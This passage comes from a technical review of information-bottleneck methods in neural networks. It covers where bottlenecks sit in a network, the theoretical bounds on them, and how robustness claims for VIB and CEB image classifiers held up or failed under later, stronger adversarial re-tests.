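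A binned estimate measures how tightly activations cluster relative to the width of the bins. Activations do cluster during training in some networks, and this may help them. Shwartz-Ziv still defended the two-phase account in his 2021 thesis. He also studied infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks, where he could calculate many of these quantities exactly, and reported that compression contributed to generalisation there. But the 2017 claim has not held up as a general law about mutual information in ordinary networks, so a designer who wants to limit the rate has to build that limit into the network.

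### Penalties that need no noise

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a measure of dependence that can stand in for mutual information. It compares two sets of similarities. For a batch of m images, let matrix A hold the similarity of every pair of inputs and matrix B the similarity of every pair of activation patterns in some layer. The similarity is usually a Gaussian function of distance, exp(−d²/2w²), with a width w that the designer chooses. Then

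HSIC(X,T) ≈ trace(A C B C) / (m − 1)²,

where C is a fixed matrix that subtracts the average from rows and columns. The result is high when similar inputs also have similar activations. With a Gaussian similarity and unlimited data, it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

A network can use HSIC at many layers at once by minimising

cross-entropy + λₓ Σ HSIC(X,T_l) − λ_y Σ HSIC(Y,T_l),

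where the sums run over the chosen layers. The network needs no random code and no separate decoder for each layer, and the gradient is well defined in a deterministic network. This makes the method convenient for comparing depths, and a later section covers the layer-by-layer results. The main cost is that each similarity matrix has m² entries.

HSIC restricts dependence at the scale set by w but doesn't limit the number of bits. In its simplest version, which uses products instead of Gaussian similarities, the HSIC between a single input and a single unit equals their squared covariance. Dividing the activation by ten then cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 but loses no information, because the next layer can multiply by ten. Designers therefore have to normalise the activations or adjust w to their scale. A low HSIC with the input doesn't imply a low rate, so the guarantees that follow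 from the data-processing inequality don't apply.

### Discrete codes and narrow layers

A codebook is a learned list of M vectors. The encoder outputs a vector, the network replaces it with the nearest entry in the list, and the decoder receives only that entry. With M = 512, one lookup passes on at most 9 bits, and an 8 × 8 grid of lookups passes on at most 576 bits.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so training usually copies the decoder's gradient to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened. Extra loss terms keep the encoder's outputs and the codebook entries close together.

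A codebook sets a hard limit on the rate because every input, even an attacker's, must map to one of its M entries. VIB penalizes only the average rate over the training images, so an unusual input may produce a code that carries far more information than average. But the codebook's limit does not determine which distinctions the entries preserve, and a tiny change can switch an image near the boundary between two entries from one to the other. The lookup also hides gradients from an attacker, so a fair test has to use the smooth substitutes described in the background section.

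The simplest bottleneck is a layer with few units, which limits the number of directions in which the representation can vary. For example, a linear layer that reduces 1,000 inputs to 10 outputs ignores changes to the input along at least 990 independent directions. An attacker can still use the remaining directions, and with continuous activations there is no limit on the information they can carry.

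A bottleneck's width does little to determine its rate. In Alemi and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the bottleneck always had 1,024 units, but the estimated rate was over 10,000 bits with β = 0 and about 45 bits with β = 0.01.

### Two recent variants

Recent work has looked for better bounds and for bottlenecks that fit into existing architectures with little change. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, address the relevance term. They train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish genuine pairs of code and label from pairs that they have shuffled. The better it can do this, the more the code must reveal about the label. If L_D is the discriminator's cross-entropy in nats, their bound is

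I(Z;Y) ≥ Ξ(ln 2 − L_D),

where Ξ is a fixed increasing function with Ξ(0) = 0. A discriminator that only guesses has a cross-entropy of ln 2, so the bound is then zero. If the code identifies ten equally common classes perfectly, the best discriminator still has a cross-entropy of 0.17 nats, because one shuffled pair in ten happens to match. The bound then gives 2.30 nats, the full entropy of the label. Because Ξ is increasing, training only has to minimise L_D and never needs to calculate Ξ.

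On MNIST, Dorent and colleagues reported 98.8% accuracy with their new bound, against 97.6% for VIB in the same setup. But Alemi and colleagues originally reported 98.9% for VIB (an error of 1.13%), using a different architecture. The two VIB results therefore differ by as much as the reported advantage of the new bound. Dorent and colleagues tested adversarial robustness with only a one-step attack.

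*IBNorm* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds compression into normalisation layers, which most modern networks already have. The usual version in transformers, LayerNorm, shifts and scales a layer's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. Before these steps, IBNorm pulls each activation towards the layer's mean. An activation at distance r from the mean moves to a distance of r/λ in IBNorm-S, ln(1 + r/λ) in IBNorm-L or tanh(r/λ) in IBNorm-T, with λ usually set to 4.

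In the IBNorm paper, IBNorm-L raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer from 71.54% to 76.83%. A reduction in mutual information probably does not explain the gain. All three functions are strictly increasing, so they can be reversed once the mean is known, and reversible steps leave mutual information unchanged. The paper's proof relies on a fall in differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous variables. But differential entropy falls whenever activations shrink, even if no information is lost.

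IBNorm-S is the same as LayerNorm, apart from the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It divides every deviation by 4, which also divides the standard deviation by 4, so the standardisation that follows cancels the change. Yet Zou and colleagues report 75.82% for IBNorm-S on the same vision transformer, 4.28 points above LayerNorm. Most of the reported improvement therefore seems to come from something other than compression, such as differences in tuning or implementation. IBNorm-L and IBNorm-T do change the shape of the distribution by shortening its tails, which may be useful for other reasons.

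### Complete and leaky bottlenecks

A bottleneck limits what the prediction can depend on only if every path from the input to the output passes through it. Such a bottleneck is complete. If some activations S reach the output by another route, the bottleneck is leaky, and the relevant quantity is the information in Z and S together:

I(X;Z,S) = I(X;Z) + I(X;S|Z).

A 10-bit code achieves nothing if S is a full copy of an earlier layer.

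Information most often bypasses a bottleneck through skip connections. A residual block computes h + g(h), where h is its input and g is a small stack of layers. A bottleneck inside g does not restrict the h that is added to g's output. To restrict everything the block passes on, the bottleneck has to act on the sum. Networks that label every pixel of an image often have long skip connections from the first layers to the last, and a bottleneck in the middle of such a network must also restrict each of these connections.

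A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, and attention also moves information between positions in that sequence. A vision transformer that divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 has 196 patch positions, often with one extra position used to predict the class. If only that extra position has a bottleneck halfway through the network, information can bypass it, because the next attention layer can collect what is missing from the patches. The designer can instead apply a bottleneck to all 197 positions at the same depth, or place one after the network has reduced the sequence to a single vector. With the first option, a limit of 10 bits per position allows up to 1,970 bits in total.

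The same reasoning applies to IBNorm in the Llama language models. Llama normalises the input to each attention or feed-forward branch, while the residual path carries the unnormalised activations past it. Even if a normalisation layer did discard information, that information could still bypass the layer through the residual path. The exception is the last normalisation layer, which all the activations pass through before the output.

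To check whether information bypasses the bottleneck, one can hold Z fixed, including its noise, and change the input. If the prediction changes, some information is reaching the output without passing through Z.

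## What the position of the bottleneck changes in principle

In theory, the information bottleneck objective does not favor any position in a network, because it is optimized over every possible encoder p(z|x) and the best encoder is the same wherever the bottleneck is placed. Position matters in practice because real encoders can represent only some of these mappings. A bottleneck after two layers can select only among features that two layers can compute. Placing it after fifty layers gives it much better features to select from, but those fifty layers then work on uncompressed input.

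### Upstream and downstream

Suppose a complete bottleneck sits directly after layer k. By the data-processing inequality,

I(X;T_l) ≤ I(X;Z) for every layer l after the bottleneck.

No such limit applies to T_1 to T_k, which can hold every pixel of the image.

Disturbances follow the same rule. Let U be a random disturbance that enters the network somewhere. If it enters before the bottleneck, it can reach the prediction only through Z, so

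I(U;Ŷ) ≤ I(U;Z).

A bottleneck can't filter a disturbance that enters after it, such as a memory error in a later layer, so a late bottleneck can filter faults from more of the network. In a 50-layer network, a bottleneck after layer 48 can filter faults from the first 48 layers, while one after layer 2 can filter faults from only the first two.

A change to the input enters before any bottleneck, so both early and late bottlenecks can filter it. However, the change may have grown by the time it reaches a late bottleneck.

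An early bottleneck instead risks losing label information. As an extreme case, let the input be four independent fair bits, and let the label be 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any three of the bits give no information about the label without the fourth. An early bottleneck that flips each bit with probability 0.1 keeps 2.12 bits of information about the input but only 0.12 bits about the label, and the best guess of the label is right 70% of the time. A late bottleneck can flip just the label bit, with the same probability, after the network has computed it. This keeps 0.53 bits of information about the input, all of it about the label, and the best guess is right 90% of the time.

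The result reverses when the input bits are redundant. If all four are copies of the label, the early bottleneck passes on four noisy copies, and the best guess, which follows the majority, is right 97% of the time. With the late bottleneck, the best guess is still right only 90% of the time, because the network reduces the four copies to one before adding the noise.

Images fall between these extremes. Neighbouring pixels mostly agree, so a large shape remains detectable under a good deal of pixel noise, but a hairline fracture in an X-ray has few redundant pixels and might not. How much label information an early bottleneck removes therefore depends on how that information is spread across the input, which varies from task to task.

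### How far a small change can carry

For a noisy bottleneck, we can put a limit on how much a change to the input affects the output. Take an image x and an altered version x′. The encoder turns them into two distributions of codes, p(z|x) and p(z|x′), and the same decoder processes both. Then

D[p(ŷ|x)‖p(ŷ|x′)] ≤ D[p(z|x)‖p(z|x′)].

This is the data-processing inequality for divergences, by which no processing step can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The joint divergence of the code and the prediction equals the divergence between the codes, because the decoder treats a given code identically in both cases. It also equals the divergence between the predictions plus a non-negative term. The divergence between the predictions is therefore no larger than the divergence between the codes.

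If the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every unit, the limit is

D[p(z|x)‖p(z|x′)] = ‖μ(x) − μ(x′)‖² / (2σ²).

Now suppose an attacker changes the input by a vector of length 0.25. With noise of 0.25 added directly to the input, the mean shifts by 0.25 and the divergence is

0.25² / (2 × 0.25²) = 0.5 nats.

With a late bottleneck, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the layers before it magnify the change 20 times. The mean then shifts by 5 and the divergence is

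5² / (2 × 1²) = 12.5 nats.

An ordinary network can magnify a change 20 times. Ten layers that each enlarge it by 35% are enough, and standard training does not prevent this.

Pinsker's inequality, which Shwartz-Ziv gives as one reason for thinking of the divergence as a distance, implies that no class probability can change by more than √(D/2). With these figures, the limit is 50 percentage points for the early bottleneck and too high to restrict anything for the late one. For Gaussian noise we can calculate the exact worst case, which is 38 points for the early bottleneck and 99 for the late one. With the early bottleneck, a class that had a probability of 89% before the attack must still have more than 50% afterwards. Certified defences, which the section on bottlenecks near the input covers, build on guarantees of this kind.

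The example is limited because a change of length 0.25 is small. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 can shift each of 3,072 colour values by 8/255, which adds up to a length of 1.74. Input noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 then allows 24 nats. Bringing this back to 0.5 nats would require a standard deviation of 1.74, which would hide the picture because colour values only run from 0 to 1.

Second, the limit in the formula depends on how much the encoder magnifies the change relative to the noise, not directly on depth. A late bottleneck could therefore do better than an early one if the encoder before it shrinks small changes. In the example, late noise with a standard deviation of 5 would also give 0.5 nats. The encoder could cancel the effect of this noise by making its activations five times larger, though a VIB penalty would discourage this.

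Third, the formula requires real noise of a fixed size. In a VIB, σ depends on the input, so an attacker may be able to change the noise as well as the mean. If the operator switches the noise off after training, as Alemi and colleagues did in one of their tests, the limit no longer exists.

When a network has two bottlenecks in sequence, the codes at the second cannot be easier to tell apart than the codes at the first. Adding the late bottleneck to the early one would therefore keep the limit at 0.5 nats or lower, however much the layers between them magnify the signal.

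### Why a low rate is not enough

The limit on the output involves the divergence between the codes of two particular inputs. This divergence and the rate are different quantities, and neither controls the other.

The clearest example is the final label, which can carry at most log K nats about the input when there are K classes, or 2.3 nats for ten classes. Few bottlenecks in practice are tighter. Yet an attacker who flips the label changes everything the output conveys. If the network is deterministic, the divergence between the outputs before and after the attack is infinite.

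The opposite case is noise of 0.25 on each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image. If the values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the noisy image could carry up to half a bit per value, or 1,536 bits in total, which is hundreds of times the rate of the label. Even so, any change of length 0.25 to the image would produce a divergence of only 0.5 nats.

The rate is an average over normal inputs, so it also misses weaknesses that only unusual inputs expose. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black. A network could multiply the brightness of one corner by a thousand and add the result to Z without raising its rate on MNIST, because a constant carries no information. An attacker who brightened that corner slightly would gain control of Z. Neither the penalty on the rate nor the relevance term would push training to remove this connection, since both are computed only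 on images with black corners.

Amjad and Geiger give a second pair of networks with equal scores and unequal robustness, small enough to check by hand. Each input has two coordinates. Inputs of class 0 lie in a thin strip along the horizontal axis, from 0 to 0.5. Inputs of class 1 lie in a thin strip along the vertical axis, from 0.5 to 1. The first network adds the two coordinates and predicts class 1 if the sum is above 0.5. The second uses only the vertical coordinate and predicts class 1 if it is above 0.25.

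If we ignore the width of the strips, both networks classify the data perfectly. With equally common classes, each network's predicted label has a rate of 1 bit and a relevance of 1 bit, so the two networks have equal scores at every β. But the first network's boundary touches the ends of both strips, where an arbitrarily small change to the input can change the prediction. The second network's boundary is at least 0.25 from every input.

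As with the earlier pair, noise before the decision helps the objective favour the more robust network. In the first network, the two classes' sums meet at 0.5, so a little noise makes them overlap. The same noise leaves the second network's classes separate, because its values are near 0 for one class and at least 0.5 for the other.

This works only to the extent that distances at the bottleneck reflect distances at the input. A deep encoder can map two nearly identical images to codes that are far apart, and noise at the bottleneck will rarely make one code look like the other. The classes then look well separated at Z even though a small change to the input would move its code from one class to the other. A late bottleneck has more layers before it in which this can happen.

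### Penalising sensitivity directly

One response is to add the missing quantity to the objective. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, add a penalty on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of codes reacts to small changes in the input. With the rate weighted by β as before, their objective is

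maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − λ Φ(Z|X),

where λ sets the weight of the new penalty and

Φ(Z|X) = E[‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖²].

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, not the network's weights. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ, this becomes

Φ(Z|X) = E[‖J(x)‖²] / σ²,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the means with respect to the inputs, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. For a linear encoder with σ = 1, the penalty is simply the sum of the squared weights, a form of regularisation that long predates information bottlenecks.

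The penalty discourages the magnification that made the late bottleneck weak in the earlier example. J(x) includes the effect of every layer before the bottleneck, so even a penalty applied at the end of the network discourages magnification all the way back to the pixels. In a single direction, magnifying 20 times with unit noise contributes 400 to Φ, while passing the input on unchanged with noise of 0.25 contributes 16. These contributions differ by a factor of 25, as do the 12.5 and 0.5 nats in the earlier example.

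Unlike mutual information, the Fisher information also depends on distances between inputs. Pensia and colleagues also prove that the final prediction is never more sensitive than the code, that is, Φ(Ŷ|X) ≤ Φ(Z|X), and that limiting Φ limits the rate, so a sufficiently insensitive code must be compressed. A compressed code can still be sensitive, as the example of the label shows.

For a small change of length ε, they relate the Fisher information to the divergence:

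D[p(z|x′)‖p(z|x)] ≈ (ε²/2) Φ(Z|X=x).

They state this as an equality up to a small remainder, but their proof shows only that the left side is at most the right side plus that remainder. The right side can be much larger because Φ adds up the sensitivity in every direction, while an attacker can push in only one direction at a time. With noise of 0.25 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the right side is 1,536 nats for a change of length 0.25, while the true divergence is 0.5 nats. A penalty on Φ may therefore discard useful detail by suppressing directions that do not need it.

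Their guarantee for classifiers is also an average over inputs. It concerns a classifier that picks the most likely class over many draws of the noise, and it depends on the margin, the difference in probability between the top class and the runner-up. For any positive number η, the share of inputs that keep their class under every change of length up to ε is at least

(share of inputs with a margin above √η) − ε²Φ(Z|X)/η,

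leaving out a remainder that is negligible for small ε. Suppose 90% of inputs have a margin above 0.5, so that η = 0.25. With Φ = 1 and ε = 0.25, at least 65% of inputs are safe. With Φ = 400, the formula guarantees nothing. Even in the favourable case, it does not identify which 65% are safe.

An artificial problem from the same paper shows why increasing robustness can reduce accuracy. The two classes are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first coordinate has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 0.2, so the most accurate linear classifier relies almost entirely on the second. It is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs, but its accuracy falls to about 50% if an attacker can move each input a distance of 1.1. A classifier that weights both coordinates equally is right only 91% of the time on unaltered inputs, but is still right 62% of the time under the same attack. Tightening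 the Fisher penalty moves the learned weights towards this equal weighting. Past a certain point, it also makes the signal too weak to distinguish from the noise, and accuracy falls to chance.

The experiments on real images are much less convincing. On MNIST, Pensia and colleagues placed a noisy code of ten units at the end of a small network. Without the Fisher penalty, robust accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack at ε = 0.1 was 2.6% for a network with two hidden layers and 14.3% for a single-layer one. Increasing the penalty raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and in the deeper network, increasing it further lowered robust accuracy too. Under PGD, robust accuracy was lower but changed with the penalty in the same way. Pensia and colleagues also say that stronger classes of attack defeated the classifier. Their theory correctly identifies what a late bottleneck leaves uncontrolled,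 but these results don't show that the penalty controls it in a deep network.

### Generalisation and the choice of layer

Tishby and Zaslavsky originally argued that compression in deep networks helps generalisation, meaning how well a network does on new examples from the same source as its training data. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) strengthens that argument with a result that depends on the layer.

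They first consider an encoder that is fixed independently of the training examples, for instance because someone trained it earlier on other data. With high probability, the gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on the n training examples then grows no faster than roughly

√((I(X;T_l|Y) + 1)/n).

Here I(X;T_l|Y) is the information that layer l keeps about the input beyond the label, which is the quantity CEB penalises. An earlier conjecture put the rate in an exponent, so each extra bit would double the data needed. In the new formula, the data needed grows only in proportion to I(X;T_l|Y).

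This formula fails if the network learns its encoder from the same examples. An encoder could memorise the label of every training image and output a fixed class for anything else. Its rate would be low and its training loss zero, but it would have learned nothing that applies to new images. Kawaguchi and colleagues credit Hafez-Kolahi and co-authors (2020) with a formal counterexample of this type.

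The repaired bound therefore has a second term. Without its constants and lesser terms, it is

gap ≲ min over l of √((I(X;T_l|Y) + I(φ_l;S))/n),

where φ_l is the part of the network up to layer l and S is the training set. The term I(φ_l;S) measures how much the learned encoder depends on the particular examples it was trained on. The bound holds at every layer at once, so the layer with the smallest sum gives the best guarantee.

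The first term falls with depth because each layer can only lose information about the input, while the second rises because each layer adds weights that can adapt to the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated both terms at five depths in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The values below, rounded to the nearest hundred, come from the network with the lowest test loss.

| Depth examined | Information beyond the label | Dependence of the encoder on the training set | Sum |
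|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the input) | 57,800 | none | 57,800 |
| 2 | 17,800 | 3,700 | 21,500 |
| 3 | 15,400 | 948,900 | 964,300 |
| 4 | 7,700 | 2,124,700 | 2,132,400 |
| 5 (last hidden layer) | 5,300 | 5,824,400 | 5,829,700 |

The sum is smallest at the second depth, near the input. At the last hidden layer, the information about the image is a tiny part of the total, so reducing it further would barely change the sum.

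These estimates are loose upper bounds that depend on noise added for the analysis. They are not literal amounts of information, since the value in the first row is more than twice the 24,576 bits of an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image. The two columns also come from different methods, so their order of size may be informative, but the exact balance between them probably isn't.

A better test is whether the estimates predict which networks generalise. Across 540 networks, the smallest of the sums at the five depths had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss. The correlation was 0.71 for the smallest value of the first term alone and only 0.30 for the sum at the last hidden layer. With a different way of choosing the added noise, the sum had no advantage. Its best version had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the rate alone.

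A smaller experiment shows that the rate does not determine test accuracy by itself. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial five-class task and constrained the estimated rate of the last hidden layer to about the same value in all of them. Test accuracy still ranged from 79% to nearly 100% among the 180 networks that fitted their training data adequately.

The bound suggests that a late bottleneck is a weak defence against memorisation when a large encoder has learned from few examples, and a more promising one when the encoder was trained earlier on other data. This evidence does not show that a designer should put a bottleneck at the second depth. The 540 networks had no explicit bottleneck, and the layer where the bound is tightest is not necessarily the one where compression would help most. The bound also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution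 as the training data, so it does not cover adversarial examples or distribution shift.

### Predictions to test

The predictions in this table follow from the theoretical arguments above and differ for each kind of disturbance. They assume a complete bottleneck and no other defence, and experiments may contradict them.

| Disturbance | Early bottleneck | Late bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise and corruptions | Helps if the corruption resembles the detail it removes; costs accuracy where fine detail matters | Helps if the earlier layers still produce recognisable features |
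| Worst-case perturbations | Gives a guarantee, but only for changes that are small relative to its noise | Gives little guarantee unless training also limits how much the earlier layers magnify changes |
| Distribution shift | Helps if the shift affects mainly low-level detail, such as the grain of a new scanner | Helps if the features that identify the class carry over to the new inputs |
| Spurious cues | Removes cues that consist of fine detail; leaves broad ones such as background colour | Keeps any cue that predicts the training labels well |
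| Wrong training labels | Has little effect if enough detail remains for later layers to memorise individual images | Discourages later layers from memorising, but a large encoder can memorise the labels before the bottleneck |
| Faults or intrusions inside the network | Offers no protection in the layers after it, which are most of the network | Can filter faults in most layers, but not in those after it |

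## Bottlenecks near the output

The first large experiments with bottlenecks in neural networks placed them in the last hidden layers. This position is convenient because an ordinary network has by then turned the pixels into one or two thousand features that a linear classifier can separate, so a simple noisy code is enough. The designer can also keep the rest of the architecture, or even reuse a network that someone else has trained. Early results suggested that late bottlenecks resisted worst-case attacks well, although there is little theoretical reason to expect this.

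### A bottleneck on top of a finished network

Alemi and colleagues attacked their MNIST networks with FGSM and with an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) that causes an error. The optimisation attack reduced an ordinary network and a dropout network to 0% accuracy, while VIB networks did significantly better over a broad range of β. When the goal was to get images of zeros classified as ones, the optimisation attack often failed against the VIB networks within its iteration limit.

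Some of this resistance remained even when β was almost zero. Alemi and colleagues attributed it to their approximately quadratic classifier, because earlier theoretical work had found that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones. If they are right, compression was not the only source of the resistance.

For ImageNet, they started from Inception-ResNet-v2, a large published network with 80.4% accuracy. They trained two further layers on the 1,536 features from its last hidden layer: a noisy code of 1,024 units, followed by a linear classifier. With β = 0.01, the new network had 80.12% accuracy, compared with 78.75% for a deterministic network of the same design.

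They then chose 30 images that the VIB network classified correctly and used the optimisation attack to try to make the network label each one "soccer ball". The attack missed its target on 13 images (43.3%). Every attack on the deterministic network and the original Inception-ResNet succeeded.

This figure measures only whether the attacker got the intended label. All 30 attacks changed the classification, so the VIB network's accuracy on the attacked images was zero.

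The attacks on the VIB network produced larger perturbations, with an average length of 43.3, compared with 14.4 for the original network and 6.5 for the deterministic one. The original network is the fairer baseline, because adding the deterministic layers made the network easier to fool. The threefold difference from the original shows robustness only if the attack found perturbations close to the shortest possible.

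### The results for CEB

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, tested the conditional entropy bottleneck on a much larger scale. They removed a network's final classification layer, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the remaining features during training, and learned a centre μ_y for each class. If f(x) is the feature vector for an image, the average penalty is

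½‖f(x) − μ_y‖²,

multiplied by a weight e^(−ρ). In terms of the standard objective, β = 1/(1 + e^ρ), so a lower ρ compresses harder: ρ = 5 corresponds to β = 0.007 and ρ = 1 to β = 0.27. They switched the noise off at test time, which makes the finished network deterministic and no slower than the original.

On CIFAR-10, they trained 25 wide residual networks with values of ρ from −1 to 5. Those with ρ below 1 fell to chance accuracy. The rest had clean accuracies between 93.9% and 95.1%, about the same as the ordinary network's 94.4% and well above the 87.3% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

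Under twenty steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the ordinary network kept 8% accuracy. Many of the CEB networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained network, which had trained on this type of attack. Under a PGD attack that limited the perturbation's L2 norm instead, some CEB networks kept more than 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary network and 45.7% for the adversarially trained one. Lower values of ρ generally gave higher robust accuracy under both attacks.

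In hindsight, two details were warning signs. First, an undefended network beat an adversarially trained one by 20 points on the L2 attack. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new attack, but the attack may instead have missed errors in the undefended network. Second, the results depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the per-pixel attack.

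Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A as well as on adversarial (PGD) attacks. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that exploit common weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, such as a reliance on texture. Each PGD attack took ten steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracies, converted from the paper's error rates.

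| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C average | ImageNet-A | PGD, limit per pixel | PGD, limit on L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.0% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, CEB | 77.2% | 43.1% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50 with augmentation, ordinary | 77.5% | 49.2% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 with augmentation, CEB | 78.1% | 51.0% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 10.3% |
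| Wide ResNet-152 with augmentation, ordinary | 79.3% | 54.5% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Wide ResNet-152 with augmentation, CEB | 80.7% | 58.2% | 18.0% | 20.7% | 32.0% |

The augmentation is AutoAugment, a set of image transformations applied during training. For ResNet-50, AutoAugment alone improved accuracy on corrupted images by 10 points, and CEB alone improved it by 4. Adding CEB to AutoAugment gained another 1.8 points, so the two are partly complementary. CEB may have had a slight advantage because Fischer and Alemi tried ten values of ρ, chose the one with the highest clean test accuracy, and compared it with a single ordinary network.

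They also measured calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The CEB networks had better average calibration than the ordinary ones on clean images and at all five strengths of corruption.

The PGD results for ResNet-50 are fragile. In the paper's preprint, Fischer and Alemi used twenty steps of the per-pixel attack instead of ten, with the same limit and step size. The standard CEB version of ResNet-50 kept less than 1% accuracy there, compared with 9.0% in the published table. The results for ResNet-152 barely differed between the preprint and the published paper.

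### The 2021 re-test

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, tested whether gradient obfuscation explained the results. Alemi, who co-wrote the VIB and CEB papers, also co-wrote this paper.

On MNIST, they rebuilt the original VIB network and trained ten copies at each β. The VIB networks again did much better than an ordinary network under FGSM, but their accuracy at ε = 0.5 looked too high. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which is right about 10% of the time. The VIB networks scored above 10%, so FGSM must have missed perturbations that would have caused more errors.

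Korshunova and colleagues then ran forty steps of PGD at ε = 0.2 from a growing number of random starting points. With enough restarts, the robust accuracy of the VIB networks fell to zero. At ε = 0.1, restarts could lower the VIB networks' robust accuracy below that of the undefended network.

Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, found the same reversal in their own MNIST networks. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, VIB had 96.5% accuracy and the ordinary network 91.0%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made VIB look more robust. Under forty steps of PGD at the same ε, however, VIB had 43.3% and the ordinary network 87.4%.

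On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues placed the bottleneck after an 18-layer residual network and several fully connected layers. Under single-start PGD, some of their undefended networks scored higher than the 45.8% reported for adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues. This alone showed that the test was unreliable for these architectures. They followed it with a stronger sequence of attacks:

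1. an improved version of PGD on the usual loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps;
2. the same attack on a loss based on the differences between output scores, again with 5 restarts of 100 steps;
3. an attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

Every undefended network fell to zero accuracy. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely between random seeds, and the best kept 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues could not identify the cause. Some of the variation may come from difficulties in training bottlenecks, and some from attacks that still failed to find some of the networks' errors.

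They also plotted how the loss of the best CEB network changed as they moved an image in two directions. The surface was flat over large areas, so gradients gave an attack little guidance. Adversarially trained networks usually have smooth surfaces without such flat areas. In the plots, the CEB network sometimes changed its prediction well within the permitted perturbation, which its objective did not penalise. The plots suggest the network may still resist much smaller perturbations.

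They concluded that information bottlenecks alone were not a strong defence and that earlier results had overestimated them. But some CEB networks did significantly better than the undefended ones under the strongest attack, so the experiments did not settle whether a bottleneck helps at all.

### A toy problem with two features

Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem in which an ideal bottleneck should produce a robust classifier. The problem has two equally common classes and two features. The first feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second feature lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.

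The best representation keeps only the sign of the first feature. It has a rate of 1 bit and a relevance of 1 bit, and it is hard to attack because most inputs need a large change before this sign flips. An attacker can reverse the sign of the second feature by adding or subtracting 1.

A simple VIB classifier nevertheless used both features, and shifting the second by 1 caused errors. Korshunova and colleagues suggest the training method, the approximate objective or the competition between its two terms as possible causes. Another possibility is that the encoder could not represent a sharp switch at zero. A smooth, noisy code would leave the class uncertain for inputs whose first feature is close to zero, so the second feature would help. The failure shows that training can produce a network that is not robust even when the ideal solution is.

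VIB did better on a second artificial problem, in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and 100 others are individually weak but together predict it almost perfectly. An attacker can shift all the weak features towards the wrong class. VIB resisted this attack better than an ordinary linear classifier, but only with its noise switched on at test time.

### What the re-test left open

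The re-test covered per-pixel attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It did not cover CEB's results on ImageNet, corrupted images, naturally difficult photographs, calibration or L2 attacks, and these results are not equally reliable.

Gradient obfuscation cannot explain the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, because nobody used the network's gradients to choose those images. It also cannot explain the gains in calibration and clean accuracy. These gains are modest but remain credible, although the re-test does not confirm them either.

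The L2 results and the ImageNet attack results are much less reliable, because they come from the kind of PGD test that failed on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 also failed almost completely in a test with twice as many steps, which adds to the doubt. Reviews still report these gains. For example, *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025) cites improved robustness to PGD on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as evidence for CEB.

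A similar dispute arose over β-VAEs, networks that compress and reconstruct images. According to Korshunova and colleagues, one group found that stronger compression made these networks more robust, and another challenged this using different measures. A third group attributed the networks' fragility to the encoder's behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, the same weakness as in the MNIST corner-pixel example.

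### CausalIB and its checks for obfuscation

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, responded directly to the re-test. Their method, CausalIB, starts from a VIB in the last layer and aims to separate an image's content from its style, such as background or colour. It adds several random disturbances r_i to the features, measures the change in output per unit of disturbance,

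w_i = (output with r_i − output without it) / r_i,

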